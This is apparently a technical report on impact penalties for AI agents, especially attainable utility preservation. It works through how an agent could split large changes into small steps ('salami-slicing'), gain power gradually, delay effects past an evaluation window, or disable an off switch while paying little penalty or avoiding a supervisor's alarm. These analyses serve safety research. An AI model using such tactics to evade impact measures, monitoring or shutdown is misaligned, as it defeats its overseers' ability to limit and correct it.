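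Looking further ahead doesn't repair the chain if the horizon moves with the agent, as it does when Turner and colleagues compare rollouts at a single later step. If the agent in the pond looks one season further each time, the deviations are 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 12. But the last comparison now runs to the end of season 4, when the pond holds 132 fish with the agent and would have held 160 without it, a gap of 28 (own arithmetic). Krakovna and colleagues' weighted rollouts also have no single end date, and they give distant effects little weight, as with the pump on the lake.

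### What the argument takes for granted

The result depends on six premises:

- The penalty is proportional to the deviation. A squared penalty makes small steps disproportionately cheap.
- The agent has no free allowance. It pays for every deviation, however small.
- Nobody discounts the penalties. A discount factor would make later steps cheaper than earlier ones.
- The scale is fixed. If the designers divide each deviation by a quantity that grows as the agent acts, later steps cost less.
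- All comparisons run to a common end date, unless the world stays still or never widens a difference.
- The agent's model of the world is accurate.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent divides each penalty by the impact of a small reference action, making one paperclip, and by a number that sets how many such impacts the designers will allow. Making the paperclip remains a single action even when the designers split other behaviour into smaller steps, so Turner argues that splitting can't lower the scaled penalty. The argument only requires that the divisor never grows. The agent re-estimates the reference impact at every step but always uses the smallest nonzero value so far, so the divisor can only shrink or stay the same.

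The common end date also causes problems. Turner gives the agent a long epoch, for example 100 years, and measures effects up to its end. He concedes that the penalty captures less and less long-term impact as that end approaches, which may encourage the agent to wait. The agent could also use some mechanism to delay an effect until after the epoch, a tactic he calls impact shunting. In the pond, the fish taken in season 3 counts as a loss of 2, although it would have had 16 descendants after three more seasons of doubling. Turner doesn't think the designers can just push the end date out to infinity, because the long-term effect of making a paperclip would probably vanish and leave nothing to divide by. Moving the date forward with the agent seems to him to make the agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would later judge the same plan differently than it does now.

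Even when the formula is right, splitting a change into small steps can reduce the penalty if the agent's model is inaccurate, because the agent is penalized for predicted deviations. Suppose its model can't register differences smaller than half a unit of water. By taking 0.4 units on each step, the agent could empty the lake in 250 steps without any penalty (own arithmetic). Turner thought inaccurate models were not very likely to allow high impact in practice, provided that nobody initially places the agent near the means of causing it, because an agent with a terrible model probably couldn't achieve much. This is less reassuring about slicing, where the model may be good enough for the task and wrong only about small effects.

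### The agent pays for the drift but may still cause it

Even if all six premises hold, the result concerns only the total penalty for a large change and doesn't prevent the agent from making it. The lake example meets every premise, and the agent still empties the lake because each unit's reward exceeds its penalty.

The result does give a rough limit on the drift when the available reward is limited. An agent that maximizes reward minus penalties won't choose a plan that scores worse than doing nothing, so its total penalty, and therefore $\beta$ times the drift, can't exceed the extra reward it expects from acting. The drift is then at most that extra reward divided by $\beta$ (own derivation). In the lake example, the extra reward is 100 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the limit is 200 units, twice what the lake holds. The limit helps only if the designers know how much reward the agent could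 collect and have set $\beta$ high enough for that amount.

Splitting a change into small steps doesn't change the total penalty, but it lowers the largest single-step penalty, from 50 to 0.5 in the lake example. A supervisor who reviews only unusually impactful actions would therefore stop an agent that drains the lake at once but miss one that drains it slowly.

### Should the penalty depend on the step size at all?

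A sum that can rise with finer steps is safe against slicing, but it also makes the penalty depend on how often the designers compare states. Suppose a robot lifts a crate off a box, takes the box, and puts the crate back, all within one second. If the designers compare states once a second, moving the crate adds nothing to the penalty. If they compare twice a second, with the crate in the air at the halfway point, its movement adds two deviations. Even more frequent comparisons would count every wobble of the arm. The designers might tune the penalty weight at one comparison rate and find that the robot won't move at a higher one.

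The problem is worse when an agent has to learn its attainable utilities from experience. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work by Tallec and colleagues, who emphasized that the value of taking an action approaches the value of being in the state as time steps shrink towards zero. One very short action hardly matters if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. AUP penalizes the difference between the value of an action and the value of doing nothing, and that difference shrinks too. If the agent empties the lake in 10,000 steps of 0.01 units, and its estimates are typically off by 0.1, the measured deviations add up to roughly 1,000 instead of 100, so the penalty is mostly error (own arithmetic).

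Turner's essay lists as an open question whether the penalty needs to be independent of action granularity. Some people had suggested to him that it should be, and he found this intuitive, but he asked whether it was necessary, given that finer steps never make the penalty more lenient. Fine steps also help with a check he proposed, called intent verification, which gives an action a prohibitive penalty unless it improves the agent's prospects for its own goal compared with doing nothing. The check is meant to catch actions whose only purpose is to lower the impact penalty. If a single action is as broad as going to the store and buying food, the agent could include such a manoeuvre and still pass, because the trip as a whole helps with the goal.

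One way to get closer to independence is to carry out the whole plan and penalize only the difference it makes. The crate would then add nothing to the penalty at any clock speed. Turner objected that such penalties aren't dynamically consistent, whereas he had a proof that his sum over actions is consistent as long as the reference impact stays constant. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) disputes that the sum has this advantage. Armstrong had already argued that impact penalties are time-inconsistent, and here he considers two possible causes: the stepwise baseline, which resets every turn, and the optimization inside the penalty, such as the search for the best policy that defines attainable utility. He concludes that the optimization causes the inconsistency. If so, consistency gives no reason to prefer a sum over actions when the measure is attainable utility.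 Turner's other reason for penalizing actions one by one, to prevent offsetting, still stands.

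## Thresholds, squared penalties and discounting: when small steps are cheap or free

Splitting a change into small steps can greatly reduce the agent's total penalty when the premises of the triangle-inequality argument fail. Designers have reasons to drop some of these premises, such as the rule that every deviation is penalized. To make the reduction easy to calculate, we change the lake example so that the agent can pump out any amount in one step, and each step uses $c$ in time or energy. As before, the agent earns $r$ for each unit of water, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

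The table shows the total penalty for emptying the lake of 100 units in equal draws (own arithmetic).

| Penalty on each step | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100β | 100β | 100β | 100β |
| First unit free | 99β | 90β | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 10,000β | 1,000β | 100β | 10β |
| Capped at 10 units | 10β | 100β | 100β | 100β |

### A free allowance on every step

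Some tolerance of small effects seems unavoidable, because no act has exactly zero impact. The article *low impact* points out that even a twitching thumb moves atoms, whose gravity will eventually exert tiny forces on the other side of the galaxy. A designer who wants the agent to carry out routine actions may therefore let it change a small amount $k$ on each step without penalty, and penalize only the excess, $\beta \cdot \max(d - k, 0)$.

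Robotics offers some evidence that such an allowance helps. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flying robot learning a hooking task loses reward when successive actions differ by more than a threshold. With the threshold, the robot completed the task at penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2, although the reward for hooking had a total weight of only 0.6. Without it, the robot succeeded only at 0.02, and training became unstable towards the end. At the higher weights, the penalty dominated the task reward. This penalty is meant to prevent jerky control and doesn't measure impact on the world, but an impact penalty that is too strict causes the same problem, and an allowance is an obvious way to reduce it.

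In the lake, with an allowance of one unit per draw, a single draw of 100 units incurs a penalty of 99β, while a hundred draws of one unit incur no penalty. Between these extremes, each extra draw lowers the penalty by β but takes $c$ from the agent's payoff, so the agent prefers a hundred small draws to one large one whenever $c < \beta$. Emptying the lake this way is worthwhile whenever $r > c$ (own derivation). This second condition doesn't depend on the penalty weight, so raising the weight discourages large draws but doesn't stop the agent from emptying the lake with small ones.

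With a penalty-free allowance of $k$ per step, the agent can drift by up to $kT$ over $T$ steps without penalty. If the designers switch from grading the agent every hour to every minute and keep $k$ the same, the free drift allowed per hour rises sixtyfold. Turner's claim that finer steps never make the penalty more lenient therefore fails when there is an allowance.

The most direct fix is to remove the allowance, but this penalizes every routine action and may produce an agent that does nothing. Designers could instead apply the allowance to the agent's total impact, as a lifetime budget does, but this makes planning harder. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With a threshold on the total, the penalty for the next unit of impact depends on how much of the allowance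 the agent has already used, and the current state may not record that. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar difficulty for agents with several objectives in strict order of importance. Researchers had proposed only a few methods for such tasks, all heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply.

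A threshold on a total can even turn back into a per-step allowance. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out a rule that applies the threshold to the most reward an agent could accumulate from now on:

$$\hat{Q}^*(s, a) = \min\big(\tau, Q^*(s, a)\big)$$

All actions whose value $Q^*$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ count as equally good on that objective, and the next objective decides between them. Suppose a designer makes low impact the most important objective and tolerates a total of 20 units. The agent could draw 20 and then do nothing forever, so the best possible total for that draw is 20 and the draw is acceptable. On the next step it can draw another 20, because the total counts only impact from the current step onward, and the lake is empty after five steps (own derivation from the rule as defined).

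### Limits, alarms and rounding

A hard limit forbids any step with a deviation above $k$ and leaves smaller steps free. The agent slices if the reward for a permitted draw, $rk$, exceeds what it loses by taking the step, and the drift can again reach $kT$. An alarm that calls a supervisor whenever a single-step penalty passes some level allows the same drift. An agent that knows about the alarm will slice if an interruption would reduce its reward more than the extra steps would. The supervisor could instead set the alarm on the total penalty over the last fifty steps, but ordinary work would then trigger more false alarms, and a slow enough agent could still drain the lake.

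A penalty weight chosen to imitate a limit may not enforce it. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight can be understood as the multiplier on an implied constraint, so the penalized agent behaves as if it were under that constraint. In the lake, however, the weight that corresponds to a total limit of 20 units is $\beta = r$ (own derivation, with free steps and a proportional penalty). At that weight the agent is indifferent to how much it takes, so it may exceed the limit.

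Rounding creates an unintended allowance. If the agent rounds its estimate of the deviation to the nearest whole unit, it can again empty the lake without penalty in 250 draws of 0.4 units, and it will do so if $0.4r > c$. Noise can lead to the same result, because designers who see the estimate fluctuate while the agent does nothing may decide to ignore deviations below half a unit.

Random rounding would repair this by penalizing the agent for a whole unit with probability 0.4 and otherwise not at all. The total penalty for the 250 draws would then average 100β and typically fall within about 8β of that (own arithmetic). But a single penalty would give little information about the action that caused it, so the agent would need more experience to learn which actions are heavily penalized on average.

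Naiff and Goel suggest that designers with an impact tolerance $\epsilon$ mainly need the impact measure to be right for changes below $\epsilon$. Above it, the measure only has to steer the agent back towards low impact. This makes the measure easier to learn, but a salami-slicing agent takes only steps below $\epsilon$. The measure therefore also has to get the sum of many small changes right, which is harder than classifying each one as small.

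### A published penalty with a one-sided threshold

The 2025 paper *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses a penalty with a threshold at zero. Like AUP, it compares the value of an action $a$ with the value of doing nothing, $\varnothing$, for several random goals, but it averages only the losses:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\min\big(0,\; Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|$$

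The measure doesn't penalize gains, but it counts every loss in full, however small. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so splitting a loss into smaller steps shouldn't reduce the total penalty. In the paper's grid world, the agent has to reach a goal, and breakable vats block some of the shorter routes. One smash action breaks every adjacent vat, up to four at once. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step. Breaking four vats in four separate actions instead of one wouldn't reduce the impact penalty, and the extra steps would lower the agent's reward by at least 0.03 (own arithmetic).

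This threshold favours combining changes into one action. If an action both lowers and raises the prospects for the same goal by 3, the penalty is zero, but if the agent causes the loss on one step and the gain on the next, it is penalized for the loss.

Adding a free allowance $k$ would change the result. Each extra step could then exempt a further $k$ of loss, which would reduce the agent's penalty by $k$ times the penalty weight and its reward by 0.01. The paper tests weights from 1 to 20. Slicing would benefit the agent with any allowance above 0.01 at a weight of 1, and above 0.0005 at a weight of 20 (own arithmetic). The penalties are also small. At a weight of 1, the agent sometimes smashed a vat just to reach the goal sooner, which suggests that the penalty for the measured loss was no greater than the gain from saving a few steps. An allowance as large as that loss would remove the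 penalty for smashing a vat even without slicing.

### Squared penalties

A squared penalty, $\beta d^2$, appeals to designers for two reasons. It is lenient towards routine actions and severe towards large ones: a deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.01β, and a deviation of 10 incurs 100β. Its slope also changes gradually, whereas a proportional penalty has a kink at zero. This helps because many learning algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its total reward. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* compares a variety of non-linear treatments of impact for agents that treat low impact as a separate objective.

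In the lake, $N$ equal draws incur a total penalty of $N \cdot \beta(100/N)^2 = 10{,}000\beta/N$. The total is 100β for a hundred draws and 10β for a thousand, and the agent can make it as small as it likes by splitting the same amount into more draws.

Step costs limit how finely the agent slices. The sum of penalties and step costs, $10{,}000\beta/N + cN$, is lowest at $N = 100\sqrt{\beta/c}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$, the best plan is about 707 draws of 0.14 units each, for a total of about 14, compared with 5,000 for a single draw. The agent empties the lake whenever the reward per unit exceeds $2\sqrt{\beta c}$, which is about 0.14 here (own derivation).

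If steps are free but time is short, the agent takes $r/(2\beta)$ units on each step, because beyond that point a little more water adds more to the penalty than to the reward. At $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this is one unit per step. At $\beta = 5$, it is a tenth of a unit, and the lake lasts a thousand steps. The weight $\beta$ affects how fast the agent drains the lake but not how much water it eventually leaves. Slower draining still helps if a town needs time to dig wells.

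Squaring the total instead of each step fixes this. If $D_t$ is the amount taken so far, the penalty for each step can be the increase in its square, $\beta(D_t^2 - D_{t-1}^2)$. These penalties add up to 10,000β for the whole lake however the agent divides it. The penalty also rises with each unit, so the agent can stop partway, which no weight achieved with a proportional stepwise penalty. At $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.025$, the penalty is 0.975 for the twentieth unit and 1.025 for the twenty-first, so an agent drawing one unit at a time takes exactly twenty and leaves eighty (own arithmetic).

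The designers must then keep a record of $D_t$ and decide what to square when outcomes are uncertain. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, shows that this kind of decision can change which policy is best. In its example, three actions bring rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) on two objectives, and the agent's score is the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards. If the score is calculated from average rewards, the best policy is to toss a coin between the first and last actions, which gives an average of 5 on each objective. If the agent averages the scores instead, the best choice is the (4, 4) action. An agent that maximizes an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards never needs to choose that action.

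Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to drain the whole lake or leave it alone. The average drift is 50, and its square is 2,500. The average of the squared drifts is 5,000 (own arithmetic). A designer who squares the average would therefore penalize this gamble half as much as one who averages the squares.

A capped penalty has the opposite fault of favoring large steps. With a cap of 10 units per step, draining the lake at once incurs a penalty of 10β, while draining it slowly incurs 100β, so the agent does better by doing all the damage in one step. In the extreme case that *low impact* describes, every available action reaches the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which one the agent picks. Among smooth penalties that depend only on the size of a step, only a proportional penalty makes the total independent of how the agent divides a change (own derivation).

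### Discounting

An agent that takes one unit on each of a hundred steps pays β each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, these charges are worth

$$\beta\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{99}) \approx 63\beta$$

at the start, compared with 100β for taking everything on the first step. This looks like a saving of more than a third. But if the agent earns $r$ when it takes each unit, the rewards shrink just as much, from $100r$ to about $63r$. Slicing leaves it with $63(r - \beta)$ instead of $100(r - \beta)$. When $r$ is greater than β, the agent would rather drain the lake at once, and when $r$ is less than β, it would rather leave the lake alone. Waiting never helps.

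The saving is real if the reward doesn't depend on when the agent takes the water. Suppose a customer pays a fixed sum $R$ on step 100 for the whole 100 units. The agent now has to choose only when to incur the penalties:

- Taking everything on the first step costs 100β.
- Taking one unit per step costs about 63β.
- Taking everything on the last step costs about 37β.

Discounting thus encourages delay more than slicing. The agent slices only if it can't leave all the pumping until the end. If the pump can move only one unit per step, the agent accepts the job when $0.37R > 63\beta$, or when R is above about 171β (own arithmetic).

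The designers could discount the reward but not the penalties, which would make the agent's plans inconsistent over time. At $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the 70th unit is worth slightly less than its 0.5 penalty when the agent looks ahead from the first step, so it plans to take 69 units and stop. When it reaches the 70th unit, that unit is worth 1 again. An agent that replans on every step therefore takes it and continues until the lake is empty (own arithmetic).

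Naiff and Goel describe a difference penalty, which penalizes the agent for the increase in its distance from a fixed baseline. They report that its discounted sum over $T$ steps is $\gamma^T$ times the final distance, so the total doesn't depend on slicing. An agent that has emptied the lake by step 100 has a total penalty of about 37β at that point, whether it used one draw or a hundred. But if the episode runs to step 1,000, the total falls to about 0.004β, because on each step with an empty lake the formula gives $0.99 \times 100 - 100 = -1$, a small bonus (own arithmetic). This repair therefore needs a fixed end date that the agent can't postpone.

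### Tipping points and changes too small to notice

The remaining difficulty is harm that a model can't trace to any single step. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, distinguishes small contributions that are harmless until together they reach a tipping point from those that increase the harm gradually.

An invented case illustrates the first. A robot makes bricks from clay that it digs out of an earth dam, one bucket per step, and earns $r$ per bucket. Removing the first 99 buckets has no effect on the village below. Removing the hundredth lets water through, and the dam collapses and destroys the village. The deviation measure covers only the village and assigns its destruction a value of 1,000.

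A robot with an accurate model receives no penalty for the first 99 buckets and a penalty of 1,000β for the last one, so it stops at 99 unless $r$ is greater than 1,000β. This saves the village for now, but the dam is one bucket from failure. If a villager digs up the next bucket, the collapse counts as the villager's doing under the stepwise baseline.

A robot whose model is too coarse predicts zero deviation for every bucket, including the hundredth, because it treats each one as too small to affect the dam. It therefore digs as long as $r > c$. After the flood, its new baseline is a world without a village, so it is never penalized for the loss.

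The nearest fix follows an argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, which Spiekermann discusses. Kagan holds that small contributions must at some point trigger a harm. Each one therefore has some chance of being the trigger, and so adds to the expected harm. Suppose the robot believes the tipping point is equally likely to be at any of the first hundred buckets. If the dam has held so far, the $n$th bucket has a chance of $1/(101 - n)$ of breaking it. At $\beta = 0.5$, the expected penalty is 5 for the first bucket, about 10 for the fiftieth and 500 for the hundredth. A robot that earns 1 per bucket won't dig at all, and one that earns 11 stops after 55 buckets (own arithmetic).

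This repair works only if the robot suspects a tipping point. It also makes the robot give up harmless work. The robot that refused to dig could safely have taken 99 buckets, and one that suspected tipping points everywhere would do almost nothing.

Gradual harm raises a different problem, because there may be no single step at which anyone notices a change. Julia Nefsky made this objection to Kagan, and Spiekermann takes the possibility seriously. He uses a version of Derek Parfit's *Harmless Torturers*, in which many people each press a button that slightly increases the voltage of an electric shock. The victim can't feel the difference any one press makes, but the full shock is excruciating.

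If a deviation measure counted only the changes in pain that the victim can notice, each press would have a deviation of zero, and the total would also be zero. The measure breaks the triangle inequality, since a chain of zero distances connects two states that are far apart. An agent could slice without penalty, and the only drawback would be having to take the steps. Designers who rely on people to judge the size of each action's effect may run into this problem (own inference).

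One fix is to measure the voltage instead of the pain, and another is to judge the presses together. Spiekermann observes that someone who causes many small carbon emissions can be criticized for the yearly total, and that the hard cases are those where each person acts only once. A salami-slicing agent repeats its small steps, so its designers can judge the total if they keep track of it. Tracking each agent's total wouldn't help with a thousand agents that each took one step.

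Measuring the underlying physical quantity has a drawback, because most physical changes don't matter to anyone. Lindner and colleagues cite earlier advice to avoid overly fine-grained descriptions of the world, since these expose the agent to irrelevant details. Naiff and Goel give an extreme case in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human being would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

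## Gradual gains in power under attainable-utility penalties

A penalty on attainable utility depends only on how much an action changes what the agent could achieve, not on physical quantities such as the mass it displaces or the voltage it adds. A tiny shift in the planets' orbits hardly affects any goal the agent might have, while control of a power station affects almost all of them. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) therefore targets power accumulation more directly than most impact penalties do. But an agent can still gain power gradually with very little penalty, for two separate reasons. The formula divides the penalty by a quantity that grows with the agent's power, and attainable utility already includes power that the agent could take but hasn't.

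### The formula and its divisor

Turner and colleagues replace the task reward $R(s,a)$ with

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and then pursues that goal optimally. The numerator sums how far the action moves each attainable utility from its value after doing nothing ($\varnothing$). The denominator sums the attainable utilities after doing nothing.

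The formula includes a divisor because the scale of a reward function is arbitrary. If the designers multiply every auxiliary reward by 100, the goals stay the same, and dividing keeps the penalty the same. In the earlier example with two goals, attainable utility was 10 and 4 after doing nothing, and 7 and 9 after acting, so the penalty is λ(3 + 5)/(10 + 4), or about 0.57λ. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the formula and calls the same divisor a natural choice when all rewards are positive.

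### Why attainable utility stands in for power

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner and his host treated power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, time and staying switched on help with most goals, so an agent that secures any of them raises many attainable utilities at once. Turner's later formal definition is similar. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), it measures an agent's ability to reach valuable future states and excludes the current state's reward, because power should reflect only what the agent can still bring about.

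Turner also notes that the penalty, before scaling, is always at least as large as the change in the agent's average ability across the auxiliary goals. This follows from the triangle inequality, since the average of absolute changes is at least the absolute value of the average change. In the two-goal example, average ability rises from 7 to 8, a change of 1, while the average absolute change is 4. The penalty can therefore overstate a change in power, for example when an action helps with half the goals and hurts the other half equally.

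Treating power as one number has limits. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power, because each is better for some goals and worse for others. It says predictions based on power are likely to work better where an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power. A single auxiliary goal can be enough for the examples below. Turner's favourite is survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running.

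### A thousandfold gain in small steps

Suppose there is one auxiliary goal with attainable utility $V$, and doing nothing leaves $V$ unchanged. The agent can raise $V$ a thousandfold, either in one action or in steps of 1%. At each step, the agent can predict how much its next action will add to $V$, but it doesn't yet count anything that later actions might add. The penalties are not discounted.

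If the agent goes from V to 1,000V in one jump, the penalty is λ(1,000V − V)/V = 999λ. If it makes the same gain in 1% steps, the penalty is 0.01λ per step, because the divisor grows after each step. The 695 steps it needs add up to a penalty of about 7λ. The table gives the penalty for the same gain in equal steps (own arithmetic).

| Number of steps | Growth per step | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
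| 1 | ×1,000 | 999λ |
| 2 | ×31.6 | 61λ |
| 3 | ×10 | 27λ |
| 10 | ×2.00 | 10λ |
| 100 | ×1.07 | 7.2λ |
| 695 | ×1.01 | 7.0λ |

Most of the reduction in penalty comes from the first few cuts. For a gain by a factor of $G$ in $n$ equal proportional steps, the total penalty is $n\lambda(G^{1/n} - 1)$, which approaches $\lambda \ln G$ as the steps get smaller. Slicing never removes the penalty entirely, since each doubling of power adds at least 0.69λ. But the total rises very slowly with the amount of power gained. In small steps, a millionfold gain incurs a penalty of about 14λ, only twice that of a thousandfold gain. At Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, the penalty for a thousandfold gain is 669 in one jump and less than 5 in small steps (own derivation).

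The argument that slicing saves nothing assumes a fixed scale, and this breaks that assumption. If the agent always divided by its initial attainable utility, the total penalty for the gain would be 999λ however it was split. The 2018 version of AUP came close to this, since it divided by the smallest reference impact seen so far. Turner remarked in 2020 that the later divisor weakens the penalty as the agent grows more powerful.

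He thought this was backwards, because the last gains may be the most dangerous. Suppose 1 is the most any agent could attain. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. The formula penalizes the first gain by 0.8λ and the second by 0.1λ (own arithmetic).

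The same scale limits how often a thousandfold gain can occur. If a goal gives a reward of at most 1 per step, its attainable utility can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that starts at half of this maximum can at most double its attainable utility, which incurs a penalty of λ in one jump and at least 0.69λ in small steps. Slicing greatly reduces the penalty only for an agent that starts with a small fraction of the attainable utility it could reach.

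The divisor has the opposite effect on losses, which incur a larger total penalty when they are gradual. An agent that cuts $V$ to a thousandth in one action incurs a penalty of 0.999λ, while making the same cut in steps of 1% incurs a total of about 6.9λ (own arithmetic).

### Power that the baseline already includes

The assumption that gains are unexpected fits an agent that learns its attainable utilities from experience and hasn't yet come across the opportunities ahead. If an agent can plan, its attainable utility already includes any source of power within reach, because attainable utility is defined assuming the agent pursues its goal optimally.

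Suppose that the only thing worth having is a prize 100 steps away, such as control of a factory, and that holding it is worth $P$ for the auxiliary goal. The agent knows the way and nothing else in the world changes. The discount factor is 0.999. From $n$ steps away, the agent's attainable utility is $\gamma^n P$, so at the start it is already 0.905P. If the agent takes a step towards the prize, then $Q(s,a) = \gamma^n P$. If it does nothing, it arrives one step later, and $Q(s,\varnothing) = \gamma^{n+1}P$. The scaled difference is

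$$\frac{\gamma^n P - \gamma^{n+1}P}{\gamma^{n+1}P} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \approx 0.001$$

Each step changes the scaled value by about 0.1%, so the total penalty over all 100 steps is about 0.1λ (own derivation). $P$ cancels out, so the penalty depends only on how much sooner the prize will arrive and is the same whether the prize is a thousand or a billion times what the agent has now.

Fixing the divisor at the agent's starting value doesn't help here, since the total penalty is then 0.105λ. A lower discount factor raises the total to about 0.4λ at 0.996 and 1λ at 0.99, because a one-step delay then matters more (own arithmetic). But it also raises the penalty on ordinary movement. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors substantially penalized any movement, because attainable utility then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings.

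The earlier off-switch example, where disabling the switch at once changes attainable utility by only 1, is the published form of this problem. Dividing that change by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the attainable utility after one idle step, gives $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which equals the penalty for one step towards the prize.

Such an agent's attainable utility rises only from 0.905P to P, so even the total measured change is small, and the agent doesn't need to slice to hide it. Its actual control, however, grows from nothing to a factory. This is still salami-slicing in the sense that matters to people nearby, but adding up the penalties correctly won't expose it.

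### Does a longer wait help?

Turner's main remedy is a longer inaction rollout, in which the agent compares acting and then waiting a week with just waiting a week. He wrote in 2020 that the longer rollout seemed to penalize all the classic scenarios in which an AI causes a catastrophe by gaining power, when the auxiliary goal is survival.

If the agent takes one step and then waits a week, it is 99 steps from the prize, compared with 100 if it only waits. The difference is still about 0.1%, and the total penalty is still about 0.1λ, because the prize is just as available after a week, or a year, as it was before (own derivation).

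The longer comparison works when the agent would permanently lose something by staying idle. Suppose its operators will switch it off during the wait unless it disables the off switch first. With survival as the goal and a discount factor of 0.996, its attainable utility after the wait is 250 if it has disabled the switch and 0 if it hasn't. Dividing the difference by the 249 attainable after one idle step gives about 1, so the penalty is about λ instead of 0.004λ (own arithmetic). The wait has to include the shutdown. If people plan to switch the agent off next month and the comparison covers only a week, the agent gets almost no penalty for preventing the shutdown.

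A rival can have the same effect as an operator. If someone else will take the prize during the wait unless the agent already holds it, the first 99 steps incur no penalty, because the agent ends the week without the prize whether it takes each step or idles. The last step incurs a penalty of about λ under Turner and colleagues' divisor, which is the attainable utility after a single idle step and still includes the prize. If the designers instead divided by what an idle agent could attain after the wait, and that were a thousandth of the prize, the last penalty would be about 999λ (own arithmetic).

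In an online exchange about the 2018 version of AUP, a commenter raised a similar case, in which people are about to put an agent in a box and the agent is almost sure it could seize control at any time. The commenter argued that seizing control now and seizing it one step later give nearly the same attainable utility, so the penalty might be arbitrarily small. Turner replied that the 2018 penalty also compares attainable utilities at the end of a long epoch, by which time an agent that had done nothing would be in the box. He added that a head start of one step isn't trivial when the unit of impact is making a single paperclip.

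The second reply is partly convincing. If making a paperclip changes attainable utility by a millionth of $P$, then each step towards the prize counts as 900 to 1,000 paperclips, and the whole walk as about 95,000 (own arithmetic). A small, fixed unit therefore puts a large penalty on reaching the prize even without a wait, but it does the same to every other useful head start. The commenter then suggested that the agent could seize control and install an irreversible automatic shutdown, timed for when people would have switched it off anyway. The long comparison would then be between two agents that are both off. Turner expected the immediate comparison to catch this, and otherwise relied on intent verification, his separate check on actions that serve only to lower the penalty.

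### Turner's four revisions

In 2020, Turner changed the formula for agents capable enough to compute optimal plans. He worked from a conjecture that goals at odds with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because pursuing them optimally involves seizing power. If so, stopping the agent from gaining power should be enough to prevent such catastrophes, even without knowing what people value.

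He made four changes in order, and the table shows the penalty after each one for two gradual processes. The first is the walk to the prize, which now counts towards the agent's own reward. The second is draining the lake of 100 units, one unit per step, with a reward of 1 for each. The penalties are this report's own calculations. They assume a discount factor of 0.999 and an agent that predicts everything correctly, and they are added up without discounting.

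| Formula after each change | Walking to the prize | Emptying the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward as auxiliary goal | 0.1λ | 0.1λ |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0.1λ | 5.1λ |
| Divided by the disadvantage of inaction | 100λ | 5,140λ |
| Only increases penalized | 100λ | 0 |

Turner's first change replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own reward function $R$. With a separate goal such as survival, a very capable agent could find a loophole. Turner imagines it building a machine that watches its behaviour and limits it to its original prospects of survival whenever it starts pursuing that goal. The agent could then gain as much power as it wanted for its real goal while its measured ability to survive stayed the same. With $R$ itself as the auxiliary goal, the agent can't become better at $R$ without changing the measurement. The penalty can only subtract from reward, so the most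 the agent can attain in reward minus penalties never exceeds the most it can attain in $R$.

This does nothing to prevent slicing, because the divisor still grows with the agent's power and the baseline still includes the prize. It may even lower the penalty for gradual gains. An agent moving towards its own prize may move away from whatever is valuable for random goals, and the original formula would have penalized those losses.

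The second change removes immediate reward from the comparison. Since $Q_R(s,a)$ includes the reward for the current step, the agent was penalized just for earning reward. Turner instead compares the values of the next states, $V_R(s')$ after acting and $V_R(s'')$ after doing nothing. This matches the definition of power that leaves out the current state's reward. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that the change is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe, because the agent is no longer penalized for what it gains in a single step.

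The penalty for walking to the prize is the same as before, since the walk brings no reward along the way. In the lake, however, the agent is now penalized for leaving itself less water to collect later. This penalty rises from about 0.01λ for the first unit to about λ for the last, because the divisor shrinks as the lake empties. At a weight of 20.5, the agent would stop with 20 units left (own arithmetic). An ordinary stepwise penalty couldn't make it stop partway at any weight.

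The third change replaces the divisor with the disadvantage of inaction, $V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, which is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally. Turner wanted the penalty to remain significant even when each change in attainable utility was small, and it does remain significant in the walk to the prize. A step closer raises attainable utility by about as much as an idle step would lose, so the ratio is $1/\gamma$, or just over 1. The penalty is now about λ per step and 100λ for the whole walk.

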